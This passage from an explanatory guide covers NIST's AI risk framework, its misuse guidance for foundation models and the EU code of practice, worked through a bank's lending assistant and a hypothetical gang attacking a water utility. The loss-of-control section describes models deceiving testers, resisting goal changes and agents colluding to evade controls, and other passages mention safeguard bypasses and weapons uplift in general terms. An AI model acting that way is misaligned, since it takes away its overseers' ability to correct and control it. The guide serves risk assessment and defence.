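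The OCC sets out sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and groups them under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a risk category of its own, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite for it. The lending bank can therefore meet NIST's request to document its risk tolerance by pointing to limits it already has. A wrong reason in a refusal letter counts against its limit for compliance risk, and a misread income counts against its limit for operational or credit risk.

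To sort systems into risk tiers, the OCC suggests looking at the consequences of a failure, how much agency people give the system, and how closely they oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

The lending assistant falls between those two. A failure can lead to someone being refused a loan or expose the bank to a discrimination case, but the assistant has little agency because it only makes recommendations and an officer decides every case. If the bank uses its own tiers of low, medium and high, medium would be defensible, but high is the better choice. The case for medium depends entirely on the officers' review, and nobody has yet tested how good that review is.

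A high tier would mean tighter limits on what the assistant may do, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and a tested fallback. The bank should also record which changes would require it to reassess the tier. Letting the assistant approve loans under $5,000 by itself would be one such change because, although the amounts are small, the assistant would be making decisions without an officer.

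The OCC calls its tiering method illustrative and expects to update the framework often. It also says it wrote the document with AI help and that a human reviewed it.

### Measure

NIST asks organisations to measure the most significant risks first and to record which risks they will not or cannot measure. It also asks them to involve internal experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors, in assessing it. They should test the system in conditions like those of real use and report how uncertain the results are.

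The bank starts with the risk of discrimination, whose likelihood score was little more than a guess. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is either high or low. A team from outside the project runs past applications through the assistant twice, changing only names and addresses, and gets nearly the same recommendations. But when it compares applicants who repaid earlier loans equally well, it finds that the assistant recommends refusal far more often for people who live on several small incomes. In this bank's area, many of these people belong to one immigrant community.

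Something similar has happened in health care. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used their past health costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but hadn't seen it in the variable they chose.

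The bank has now found a way for the harm to happen, which changes its table. If it raises the likelihood from 2 to 3, expected harm rises from $1 million to $10 million a year. The bank can't launch the assistant in that form.

The team also tests the summaries on 1,000 past files and finds a serious error in 20 of them, or 2%. Across 20,000 applications that would be 400 errors a year. Officers who reviewed the same files caught 15 of the 20, which leaves about 100 a year, as the table assumed. However, 15 out of 20 is a small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the number of missed errors anywhere from 40 to 200. (The section on testing explains how to design tests that give firmer answers.)

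The bank has no good way to measure the chance that the developer leaks its files. It records this limitation too, and keeps tracking the risk with whatever evidence it has, such as the developer's past incidents.

### Manage

For each high-priority risk, NIST lists four possible responses: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The bank uses all four.

The bank mitigates the misstatements with ordinary software that compares every figure in the summary with the figure on the form. In tests, it catches 90% of the errors. The bank avoids the problem with refusal letters by having the officer pick the reasons from a list that its lawyers have approved, instead of letting the assistant draft them. It also switches off recommendations for applicants with irregular incomes. An officer assesses those applicants from scratch, and a second officer reviews every refusal. The bank transfers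 part of the risk of a leak by making the developer liable in the contract, though this protects only the bank's money and does little for an applicant whose bank statements are on the internet. The bank accepts the risk that the model disappears, because its officers worked without the assistant before and could do so again.

The bank then records the residual risk. For the misstatements, the entry might read:

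> We expect about 10 uncaught errors a year. Of 400 errors, the software catches 90% and officers catch three-quarters of the rest. This assumes that officers stay as careful as they were in the trial. The head of consumer lending owns the risk, and the chief risk officer has accepted it. We will review it in six months, or when the developer changes the model.

People tend to leave out the sentence about officers, but without it a later reader can't tell what would make the number wrong.

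In the subcategory on this step, NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and adding risks together requires a common unit. The bank can add up dollars or count wrongly refused applicants, but a total of its scores from 1 to 5 would be meaningless. A common unit also helps when the bank reports risks to its board. In October 2026 NIST published a draft on managing technology risks, including those from AI, as part of an organisation's overall portfolio of risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the draft aims to describe such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks.

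Finally, somebody decides whether the assistant goes live, and somebody has the authority to switch it off. NIST lets the bank decide how much risk is acceptable. But if a system is already doing severe harm, is about to do significant harm or could cause a catastrophe, NIST says the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the risk is under control.

### Outcomes without methods

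All 72 subcategories describe outcomes. Under Measure 2.11, for instance, the bank should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The subcategory includes no metric, sample size or passing score.

NIST had good reasons not to prescribe particular methods or metrics. It meant the framework for organisations of every size in every sector, and a method that suited a bank could be useless to a hospital. Methods also go out of date quickly, and in 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. If it had set a metric anyway, companies might have tuned their systems to it, and NIST lists gaming among the pitfalls of measurement.

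The drawback is that following the framework proves little. If the lending bank had stopped after swapping names and addresses, it could still have said truthfully that it had evaluated bias and documented the results, as could a competitor that ran the second comparison. An outsider who reads only that both banks "use the NIST framework" can't tell them apart. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the framework has no certification that could show the difference.

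The framework is probably hardest for small organisations to use, because they have to supply the missing methods themselves. A large bank has statisticians who know several ways to test a lending model for discrimination, while a credit union with 40 employees may have nobody who does. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges, and the Playbook helps a little. NIST also concedes that a risk framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable.

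### Profiles

NIST adds detail mainly through profiles, which are versions of the framework for one setting or technology. On the website for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes a profile as an implementation that reflects the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The bank could therefore write one for lending.

The best-known profile is NIST's own for generative AI, published in July 2024. It covers twelve risk areas and, by Dhiman's account, proposes more than 200 actions, each tied back to the four functions. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the areas:

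- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and the system work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- the value chain, meaning components and data from suppliers

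The list is most useful to the bank as a check on its own risk table. The bank can dismiss weapons and obscene content in a line each. The table already covers confabulation, privacy, bias and the value chain in some form, but not human-AI configuration. The bank had treated its officers only as a safeguard, and none of its five risks is about them trusting the assistant too much.

More than 200 actions are a lot to sort through, and somebody has to decide what comes first. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, made that choice for the developers of large general-purpose models. Their profile comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and is not a government document, but it follows NIST's subcategories. They marked 11 of the 72 as high priority and call proper work on those the minimum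 they expect of users. In brief, a developer should:

- set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5)
- identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts, and ask whether any could be catastrophic (Map 1.1 and 5.1)
- have red teams look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2)
- put controls in place throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4)
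- report the risks to customers, regulators and others (Govern 4.2)
- go back over all of this at each decision to proceed (Manage 1.1)

The remaining priority, under Govern 2.1, is to divide the work between companies. Barrett and colleagues say that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. This rule is sensible for the lending assistant. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it for hidden weaknesses. Only the bank knows its applicants, so it should test for unfair refusals.

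But a developer's priorities can be wrong for a deployer. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, is not among the eleven, although the profile does discuss discrimination elsewhere, including under Map 5.1 as something that could go wrong in many places at once. A bank that copied the list as its own minimum would give lower priority to the test that found its worst problem. The profile itself states that it doesn't contain all the guidance that applications in particular industries may need.

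### The draft version 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the announcement has the same four functions, so a bank that has organised its records by Govern, Map, Measure and Manage can probably keep them that way.

The version number suggests that the changes are large, because under the rules NIST set out in 2023, it changes the first digit only for major revisions. Some users had expected a minor revision, which would have been numbered 1.1, and a guide from March 2026 was titled *NIST AI RMF 1.1*. The guide traced the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

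The first places to compare in the two versions are therefore Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Govern 3 needs particular care because in version 1.0 it also includes Govern 3.2, on defining people's roles in overseeing AI, which has little to do with diversity policy. If NIST removed the whole category without moving Govern 3.2 elsewhere, the bank would lose the part of the framework that deals most directly with its loan officers.

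A draft of the framework does not replace the current version until NIST finalises it. After that, state laws and contracts that mention the framework may refer to either the old version or the new one, depending on their wording.

### Failures of the whole system

Suppose the bank has done everything described so far, and the assistant works as tested. Officers now need 15 minutes for a file, so each can do 20 a day. Four officers can handle all 20,000 applications, so the bank moves the other six to different work. The four rarely see an error, because the software catches most of them, and they begin to skim. The bank tracks how often officers agree with the assistant, sees the figure rise and takes it as a sign that the assistant is improving.

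The bank has largely lost the safeguard it relied on most, even though the model is as accurate as before, the software still catches 90% of errors, and the officers are doing what the bank asked of them.

Kroll and colleagues argue that responsible-AI work routinely misses failures of this kind. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of the study of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Systems safety treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people, incentives and rules, in which accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Benchmarks, red-teaming and filters test components, which they say is necessary but can't establish that the system is safe.

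One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in key ways that pilots weren't told about, and fatal accidents followed. A bank that relies on a developer's test results is making a similar argument, since the developer didn't test with the bank's own officers or applicants.

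They also object to a common calculation, in which engineers multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, get a very small number and treat the risk as negligible. The bank's entry for residual risk uses this calculation. Of 400 errors, the software misses 10% and officers miss a quarter of those, which leaves 10. This is correct only if the officers are as good at catching the remaining errors as they were at catching errors in general. But the software mostly fails on badly scanned pages, and the officers read the same bad scans. If they caught none of the errors the software missed, 40 would remain. If hurry cut their catch rate from three in four to one in four, 30 would remain. The same hurry would also weaken the second officer's review of refusals, so a single change in workload would undermine the safeguards for two of the five risks.

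Kroll and colleagues' harshest criticism is that auditing and documentation can become rituals that organisations perform without checking whether they lead to safer outcomes. They are criticising the AI field in general, but NIST's framework is clearly open to the same criticism, because dozens of its subcategories include the word "documented".

The framework already contains much of this criticism. NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and says that risks can arise from how the technology interacts with the people who operate it and the setting they work in. It warns that people may assume AI works well everywhere, that laboratory results may differ from those in real use, and that addressing the aspects of trustworthiness one by one will not make a system trustworthy. Several subcategories cover people's roles in overseeing the system, their proficiency with it, and whether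 those affected can appeal. A bank that took these subcategories seriously would have asked what happens when the officers' workload changes, so on this reading the lending bank failed because it applied the framework narrowly.

That is a fair answer to the criticism that NIST ignores people, but it doesn't address how organisations behave. The framework lets them choose among subcategories, and a bank short of time will tend to choose the ones it can test with software. NIST gives few procedures of any kind, and none for finding failures that arise between components.

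The best-known method in systems safety, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses to prevent and works backwards. For a bank whose loan officers use an AI assistant, one such loss is a sound applicant not getting a loan. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The bank sets the officers' workload, the officers can overrule the assistant, and reports on their decisions go back to the bank. For each of these actions, the analyst asks how it could be harmful, or fail to happen when needed, while everything is working normally. An officer might not overrule a bad recommendation, for example, because there are 12 more files to read before five o'clock. The bank's reports would then show officers agreeing with the assistant more often, which the bank could mistake for good news.

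The bank could do this under Map in NIST's framework and add "officers stop checking" to its table as a separate risk. The safeguards are cheap. The bank could limit the number of files per officer, and each week it could slip a few summaries with known errors into the queue and count how many the officers catch. That count would replace the assumption in its residual-risk entry with a measurement.

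It is hard to say how much safer this would make the bank. The evidence against relying on component checks comes largely from studies of disasters, where investigators nearly always find rushed staff and ignored warnings. Plenty of organisations with the same faults never have an accident, and they are rarely studied. The disaster studies therefore show that component checks can miss fatal problems, but not how often they do, or how often a systems analysis would have found the problems in time. A few days of analysis is still worthwhile for a high-tier system like this one, but the bank can reasonably skip it for a chatbot that tells customers when the branch opens.

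## Assessing and limiting the severe risks of general-purpose models

A bank that buys a language model can test it for unfair loan refusals, but can't easily find out whether it would help a criminal gang attack a water company. The bank sees only its own users' requests and can't run the model with the safeguards off, so assessing this risk falls mostly to the developer. Two documents describe this work in detail: NIST AI 800-1 (the Safety Institute's draft on misuse) and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

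AI 800-1 is still a draft. Comments on its second version closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST still listed that version as a current draft on 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also included the superseded July 2024 version. In early December 2026, the news page of NIST's AI centre showed no announcement of a final text. The centre has worked on separate documents about parts of the subject, such as the statistics of model evaluations, monitoring after release, and uplift studies. These may eventually replace the draft's advice on measurement. None appears to cover whether to release a model, so a developer who wants public US guidance on that decision still has to use the 2025 draft.

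### From a threat profile to a release decision

The January 2025 draft has seven objectives. Suppose a developer is planning a model that it expects to be much better than its last one at finding software flaws.

Work on Objective 1, identifying misuse risk, starts before training. The developer looks at proxy models, which are already in use and have similar capabilities to the planned model, and collects evidence on how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. It uses this evidence to forecast what the new model will be able to do. Then it writes threat profiles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that each profile describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and the harm itself.

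One profile might be a small criminal gang that wants to shut down a water company's control systems and demand a ransom. The gang has to find a way in, move through the network, stop the pumps and collect the money without getting caught. The model could help a lot with finding a way in but hardly at all with collecting the money. If most gangs fail at that last step, a model that is better at finding ways in changes little. Finding ways in also belongs in other profiles, because a foreign intelligence service would use that skill differently.

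For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact. The institute also suggests comparing past risk predictions with what proxy models led to, where the information is available. If a developer has predicted serious misuse three times and found none, it may be overestimating the risk, or its monitoring may be missing misuse.

Objective 2 is to plan. The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards, works out the staff and time they need, and writes down what it will do if they prove inadequate. If a reliable misuse filter takes nine months to build and the launch is in six, a developer that discovers this before training can adjust much more easily.

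Objective 3 is to protect the model from theft, "if necessary". Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. The draft's firmest advice is that a developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorised access, and should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has risen.

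Under Objective 4, the developer measures the model's capabilities, starting with quick automated tests. A low score can indicate that the model lacks a dangerous skill. If the result is inconclusive or worrying, the developer should run slower, more realistic tests. Testers should use better prompts, extra tools or further training to get the model's best performance, because attackers will try to do the same. Red teams then attack the safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have.

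Objective 5 covers the decision to release a model. The developer estimates the residual risk of each planned form of release. If that risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, spend more time measuring the risk, or release the model to fewer people. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety because people keep finding new uses for a model, and new ways around its safeguards, long after testing ends. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

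Under Objective 6, the developer watches for misuse after release and responds to it. Automated scans flag possible misuse, and people check the results. The developer also promises not to sue or ban researchers who report flaws in good faith, and pays rewards for such reports. Under Objective 7, the developer regularly publishes reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other developers. If some details could help an attacker, the developer can instead share them with a smaller group, such as national security officials.

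### Marginal risk, worked through

AI 800-1 applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Suppose that 100 gangs a year each try once to shut down a water company. Without the model, 1% succeed, so there is one success a year. If they all use the model, 3% succeed, so there are three. The marginal risk is the two extra successes a year, because the other one would have happened anyway.

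Now the developer adds identity checks and a filter for attack requests, and these turn away 80 of the 100 gangs. Those 80 still attack without the model, and 1% of them succeed, which gives 0.8 successes. The other 20 get through and succeed 3% of the time, which gives 0.6. The total is 1.4, or 0.4 more than without the model. If the safeguards turn away only 50 gangs, the total is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model adds one success a year.

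The general calculation is:

extra successes = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × share of attempters who still get to use the model

A developer can use this to turn a limit on risk into a target for its safeguards. If it accepts at most 0.5 extra successes a year, and the model would add two without safeguards, the safeguards have to turn away at least 75% of the gangs. A developer that wants a margin of safety might aim for 0.25 extra successes, which would mean turning away 87.5%.

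The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can yet measure most of the inputs well:

- **Success rates.** Testers can't shut down a real water company, so they use stand-ins, and performance on a stand-in may not carry over. Small rates are also hard to tell apart. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 770 people in each group to distinguish 1% from 3% reliably. Real attacks are no easier to learn from. If the true average rose from one success a year to three, about one year in five would still have no more than one.
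- **The number of attempts.** Victims may never notice a failed attack, or may not report it. The model can also change the number. If it made the crime look easy enough to attract another 50 gangs, and 3% of them succeeded, that would add 1.5 successes a year before safeguards.
- **The share who get through.** The institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says few techniques exist for testing whether they are adequate in real conditions. One gang can post a working bypass online, and the share turned away could then fall from 80% to almost nothing within days. The gangs that get through are probably also the most skilled, so neither the 1% nor the 3% need apply to them.

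These uncertainties multiply. If the success rate with the model were 2% instead of 3%, the developer with 80% effective safeguards would be adding 0.2 successes a year, which is below its limit of 0.5. If the rate were 10%, it would be adding 1.8, well above the limit. Marginal risk is still the right quantity to estimate, but a developer that reports "0.4" without a range greatly overstates how precisely it knows the risk.

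Another problem is that the institute recommends counting existing models among the tools attackers already have, which can hide risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model raises the gangs' success rate by 0.4 percentage points over the previous one. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.4 percentage points, yet together they would have raised the rate from 1% to 3%. It would be better to report two figures, one relative to the models already available and one relative to no AI.

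### Cyber misuse

The institute's appendix on cyber misuse describes three ways a model can increase attacks. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, attainment raises the success rate, and accessibility brings in people who couldn't have attacked before. Each corresponds to a term in the calculation above.

For common crimes, the institute suggests starting from total yearly harm instead of counting individual attempts. In its example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so attackers can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If that kind of crime now costs $400 million a year (an invented figure), the marginal risk is a quarter of that, or $100 million. The institute warns that the real effect will probably differ. It may be smaller because the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger because quicker attacks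 attract more criminals.

Cyber skills are easier to measure than biological ones because testers can build a realistic network, isolate it and let the model attack it. Many testers also use puzzles from hacking competitions. These are smaller and simpler than real software and are designed to be solvable, so a score is a poor guide to how well the model would attack a bank. Scores are more useful for comparing models, because a new model that does worse on the puzzles than models already on the market is probably no better at finding real flaws.

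Safeguards are harder, however, because a programmer who wants to fix flaws in code and a gang that wants to exploit them can type the same request. The institute concedes that developers may be unable to block such misuse without also blocking some legitimate work. It suggests watching accounts over longer periods, where patterns are easier to see, and releasing the model in stages so that verified defenders get it before attackers do. The White House's 2026 framework takes a similar approach with its "trusted partners". A head start helps only if defenders use it, but many organisations are slow to install fixes, and some old systems can no longer receive them.

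### Chemical and biological misuse

The institute's advice on chemical and biological weapons depends much more on cooperation with government. A developer knows what its model can do, but officials know more about who might want to use it and what those people lack. The institute suggests three profiles of attackers who don't work for a state: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with about PhD-level scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

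The developer then asks which barriers the model would lower for each of them. Technical barriers include the practical know-how to carry out a procedure and to work out why it failed. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers that screen their customers. Motivational barriers are easy to overlook, but a model that makes a complex project look manageable, or removes the need for accomplices, could persuade someone to try.

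Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, matters a lot in this comparison. A trained scientist with a laboratory may already be able to make a known agent, so the model adds little. Good advice could add more for a novice, who starts with almost nothing, but the novice would still lack a laboratory. The institute therefore recommends ranking scenarios by severity, how much difference the model would make, and how likely it is to get people past particular barriers.

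Realistic laboratory studies are expensive, so the institute suggests that developers with fewer resources compare their new model with one that others have already studied. The draft's example seems to contain an error. In it, laboratory studies found that model A gives "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and the developer of model B concludes that its own risk is manageable because B does much worse than A on related questions. But a model can do worse than a dangerous model and still be dangerous, so the reasoning works only if model A's uplift was *insufficient*, which is presumably what the institute meant. Even then, the comparison doesn't help a developer whose model scores higher than all earlier models.

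Safeguards depend on how much legitimate use a capability has:

| Type of capability | Example | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing scientific literature | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| Important legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Also proof of a research institution and closer monitoring |
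| Almost entirely harmful | Getting around the screening of DNA orders | Highly restricted, with continuous monitoring |

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute lists several weaknesses of this method: the model may infer the missing knowledge from related biology, someone who steals the weights can train it on the missing material, and honest researchers lose a useful tool. When tests give conflicting results about a model's abilities, the institute advises caution, because wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could have very serious consequences in this field.

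### Models with public weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It can't withdraw the model later, and users can remove the model's refusals or run it where nobody is monitoring. In the gang example, the share of gangs that can use the model freely could rise from 20% to nearly 100%, and the marginal risk would go from 0.4 extra successes back to about two.

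The developer can still try to make the model less useful to the gangs. If filtering the training data reduced their success rate from 3% to 2%, the marginal risk would be one percentage point. The institute also suggests using training methods that make refusals harder to remove, giving people a way to report misuse, and working with hosting platforms against versions altered for harmful purposes. Before publishing the weights, the developer can offer the model through its own servers for a while and watch how people use it. This is probably the most valuable step, because it produces evidence while the developer can still decide not to publish.

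Marginal risk can also favour open release, because another open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) made this argument in its comments on the July 2024 draft. It cited a report by another Commerce Department agency, which warned against restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NIST says it revised the guidelines to support proportional use by open-model developers and to put more emphasis on marginal risk. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

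### The EU code's version of the same work

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU code follow a similar sequence, but they commit to each step. They first write a framework describing their whole process, then apply it to each model with systemic risk.

When identifying risks, a signatory must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, collects outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

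The signatory then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. These are usually tiers of capability, such as "gives a novice substantial help with making a known biological agent". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the signatory has defined in advance which further capabilities would be a concern. The criteria also need a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess it again before going ahead.

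The mitigations are much the same as in AI 800-1: data filtering, refusals, monitoring, staged access and protection of the model's weights. Finally, the signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and explains in it why it considers the risks acceptable.

| | AI 800-1, January 2025 draft | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
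| Risks | Deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, including sexual images of children and of real people without consent | Four named risks, including loss of control, plus a search for others |
| Acceptable risk | The developer's own tolerance, with no threshold needed in advance | The developer's own criteria, set in advance and justified |
| If risk is too high | Decide whether to change or delay the release | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
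| Independent testers | One factor in choosing a red team | Generally required, with exceptions |
| Who sees the results | The public and others, in as much detail as the developer thinks safe | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. To assess this risk under the EU code, developers look at what the model can do, such as copy itself or work alone for long periods, and what it tends to do, such as deceive its testers or resist changes to its goals.

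AI 800-1 contains no comparable assessment, which is odd because its definition of a dual-use foundation model, taken from Biden's 2023 order, lists "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" as one of three dangers. A model that poses this danger is therefore within the document's scope. But the method starts from a malicious person, and there is no such person to put in the threat profile when a model misleads its testers of its own accord. The marginal risk calculation doesn't transfer well either, because "attempts" has no obvious meaning and the success rate without the model is zero. The gap also widened slightly between drafts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's July 2024 draft included aiding "deception and obfuscation" in its introductory list of misuse risks, but the January 2025 draft dropped those words.

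In its March 2025 comments, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked NIST to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since agents might drift beyond their intended task and even collude with other agents to get around controls. IST acknowledged that research on this was still underdeveloped. Developers can still use some of the draft's advice on untrustworthy employees, because logging actions, limiting access to the weights and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive steps would also help to restrain a misbehaving agent.

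AI 800-1's omission of loss of control is serious for a developer using the guidance now, although there was a reasonable case for limiting the document to misuse in 2025, when misuse alone took nearly sixty pages and evidence on loss of control was thinner. NIST's generative AI profile doesn't include loss of control among its twelve risk areas either. A developer that wants one process for both the US and EU markets should probably start from the EU code and use AI 800-1's appendices for the detail on weapons and hacking.

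### Who decides what is acceptable

The EU code and AI 800-1 both leave the developer to set the limit, and neither specifies a maximum number of expected deaths or successful attacks. They differ on whether the developer must commit to its limit before it sees the results, and on whether anyone can challenge its choice.

The July 2024 draft was closer to the EU code on the first point. The institute recommended that developers set and document a risk threshold for each threat profile, and widen access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". In January 2025 it recommended that developers consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" and decide whether to modify or delay a release that they couldn't make safe enough. The earlier text had also mentioned cancelling the release. The January version still asks developers to record why they judged a release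 to be within their tolerance, and still lists delaying further development as a safeguard.

SIIA argued that the original objective on release would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet, and perhaps impossible for a developer of open models. It admitted that the benchmark was subjective, because it was each organisation's own risk tolerance, but feared that people would come to expect zero risk. It also pointed out that lawmakers, including Colorado's, had begun writing NIST's voluntary documents into statutes. The concern about statutes was realistic, but the fear about zero risk was weaker, because a company that wrote down a limit of 0.5 extra successes a year would have openly set a limit above zero.

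The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked for the final version to include a recommendation on risk thresholds. A good argument for thresholds is that, without them, a developer decides how much risk is too much when it already has a finished model, a launch date and a competitor about to release something similar. A numerical risk threshold is pointless if nobody can tell 0.2 extra successes from 1.8, but capability tiers like those in the EU code are easier to check. Testers can find out whether novices complete a particular laboratory task with the model's help, even if nobody knows how many attacks would follow.

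The EU code has a clear advantage over AI 800-1 in how it handles developers' choice of risk limits. Suppose two developers both estimate that their models add 0.4 successes a year, and one tolerates 0.5 while the other tolerates 0.1. The first releases its model and the second doesn't, yet both have followed AI 800-1. Under the EU code they could also choose different limits, but the first would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, which can ask for more information, and the Commission can impose fines. How much this helps depends on whether the office has enough experts to recognise a weak justification.

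### What commenters asked for and what changed

NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July 2024 draft. NIST described its main changes but didn't say which comments led to them, so linking comments to changes is partly guesswork.

The institute responded most clearly to comments on the supply chain. SIIA had complained that the earlier draft gave developers too much responsibility, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had also wanted it to cover other parties. The institute met both requests with a section on other parties in the January 2025 draft. SIIA had also wanted practices that lacked technical guidance to be labelled "aspirational". The institute didn't use that label, but it added a note that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science.

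The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for separate treatment of open and closed models and for a way to report misuse after release. The January 2025 draft includes some material on both. The think tank also asked the institute to address systems of several agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to another. The institute mentioned agents in the cyber appendix, mainly as tools for automating attacks, but did not include this spread in its list of challenges. In March 2025, IST again asked for a discussion of agents.

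In its comments on the July 2024 draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended arranging the objectives by stages in a model's life and separating the collection of information about misuse from the response to it. The revised draft includes a diagram that matches the objectives to those stages, but it still combines collection and response in Objective 6. IST found even the diagram's stages too loose to be useful and proposed seven others, from data collection to maintenance. It also proposed adding a practice of studying which misuse had escaped detection and why. This would be worthwhile, because a developer that counts only the misuse it catches can't tell whether a low count means that the model is safe or that the filter is poor.

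EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) made the broadest objection. The privacy group opposed leaving bias out of the document because attackers can exploit bias. In one of its examples, someone deliberately introduces bias into a model that financial firms use and destabilises a market. The institute kept the narrow scope. EPIC's example is serious, but it describes an attack on a model, which fits better in security guidance than in a document about people misusing a model's abilities.

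EPIC had a stronger case when it criticised the draft's "light-touch approach" to privacy. A developer that looks for misuse has to examine conversations in which people may discuss their health or their marriages. Both drafts recommend protecting users' privacy during monitoring but give little detail on how. CDT returned to the subject in its comments on the January 2025 draft, recommending methods that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information about what users ask. These methods are good for spotting trends, but to block a particular gang, a developer eventually has to look at that gang's account.

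CDT called the new draft "a marked improvement" but wanted more emphasis on independent experts, including social scientists who study how criminals behave. The institute had weakened its advice on this. In July 2024 it told developers to rely on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. By January 2025 it listed independence as one of several factors to consider. CDT accepted that developers may need their own staff for sensitive work but didn't want developers to rely on employees alone, because employees have an interest in the result.

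CDT also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each document it wanted developers to write, because a record for internal use should look different from a report for outsiders. The institute has not published a revised draft since CDT, IST and others commented in March 2025, so they cannot yet see whether it accepted any of their suggestions.

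## Testing models so that the results can be trusted

The lending bank's officers caught 15 out of 20 errors in a test, so the bank assumed that they catch three-quarters of the assistant's errors. Developers deciding whether to release a model and officials reviewing it before release also rely on test results. NIST has begun to write guidance on how to produce these results and how far to trust them.

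Much of this guidance is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that evaluators score in the same way for every model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on how to run them. A few weeks later, NIST's *New Report* presented AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics. Another draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced AI 200-2, for organisations that need to design their own assessments.

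| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First public draft, 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark scores | Published in February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing a tailored assessment | First public draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First public draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

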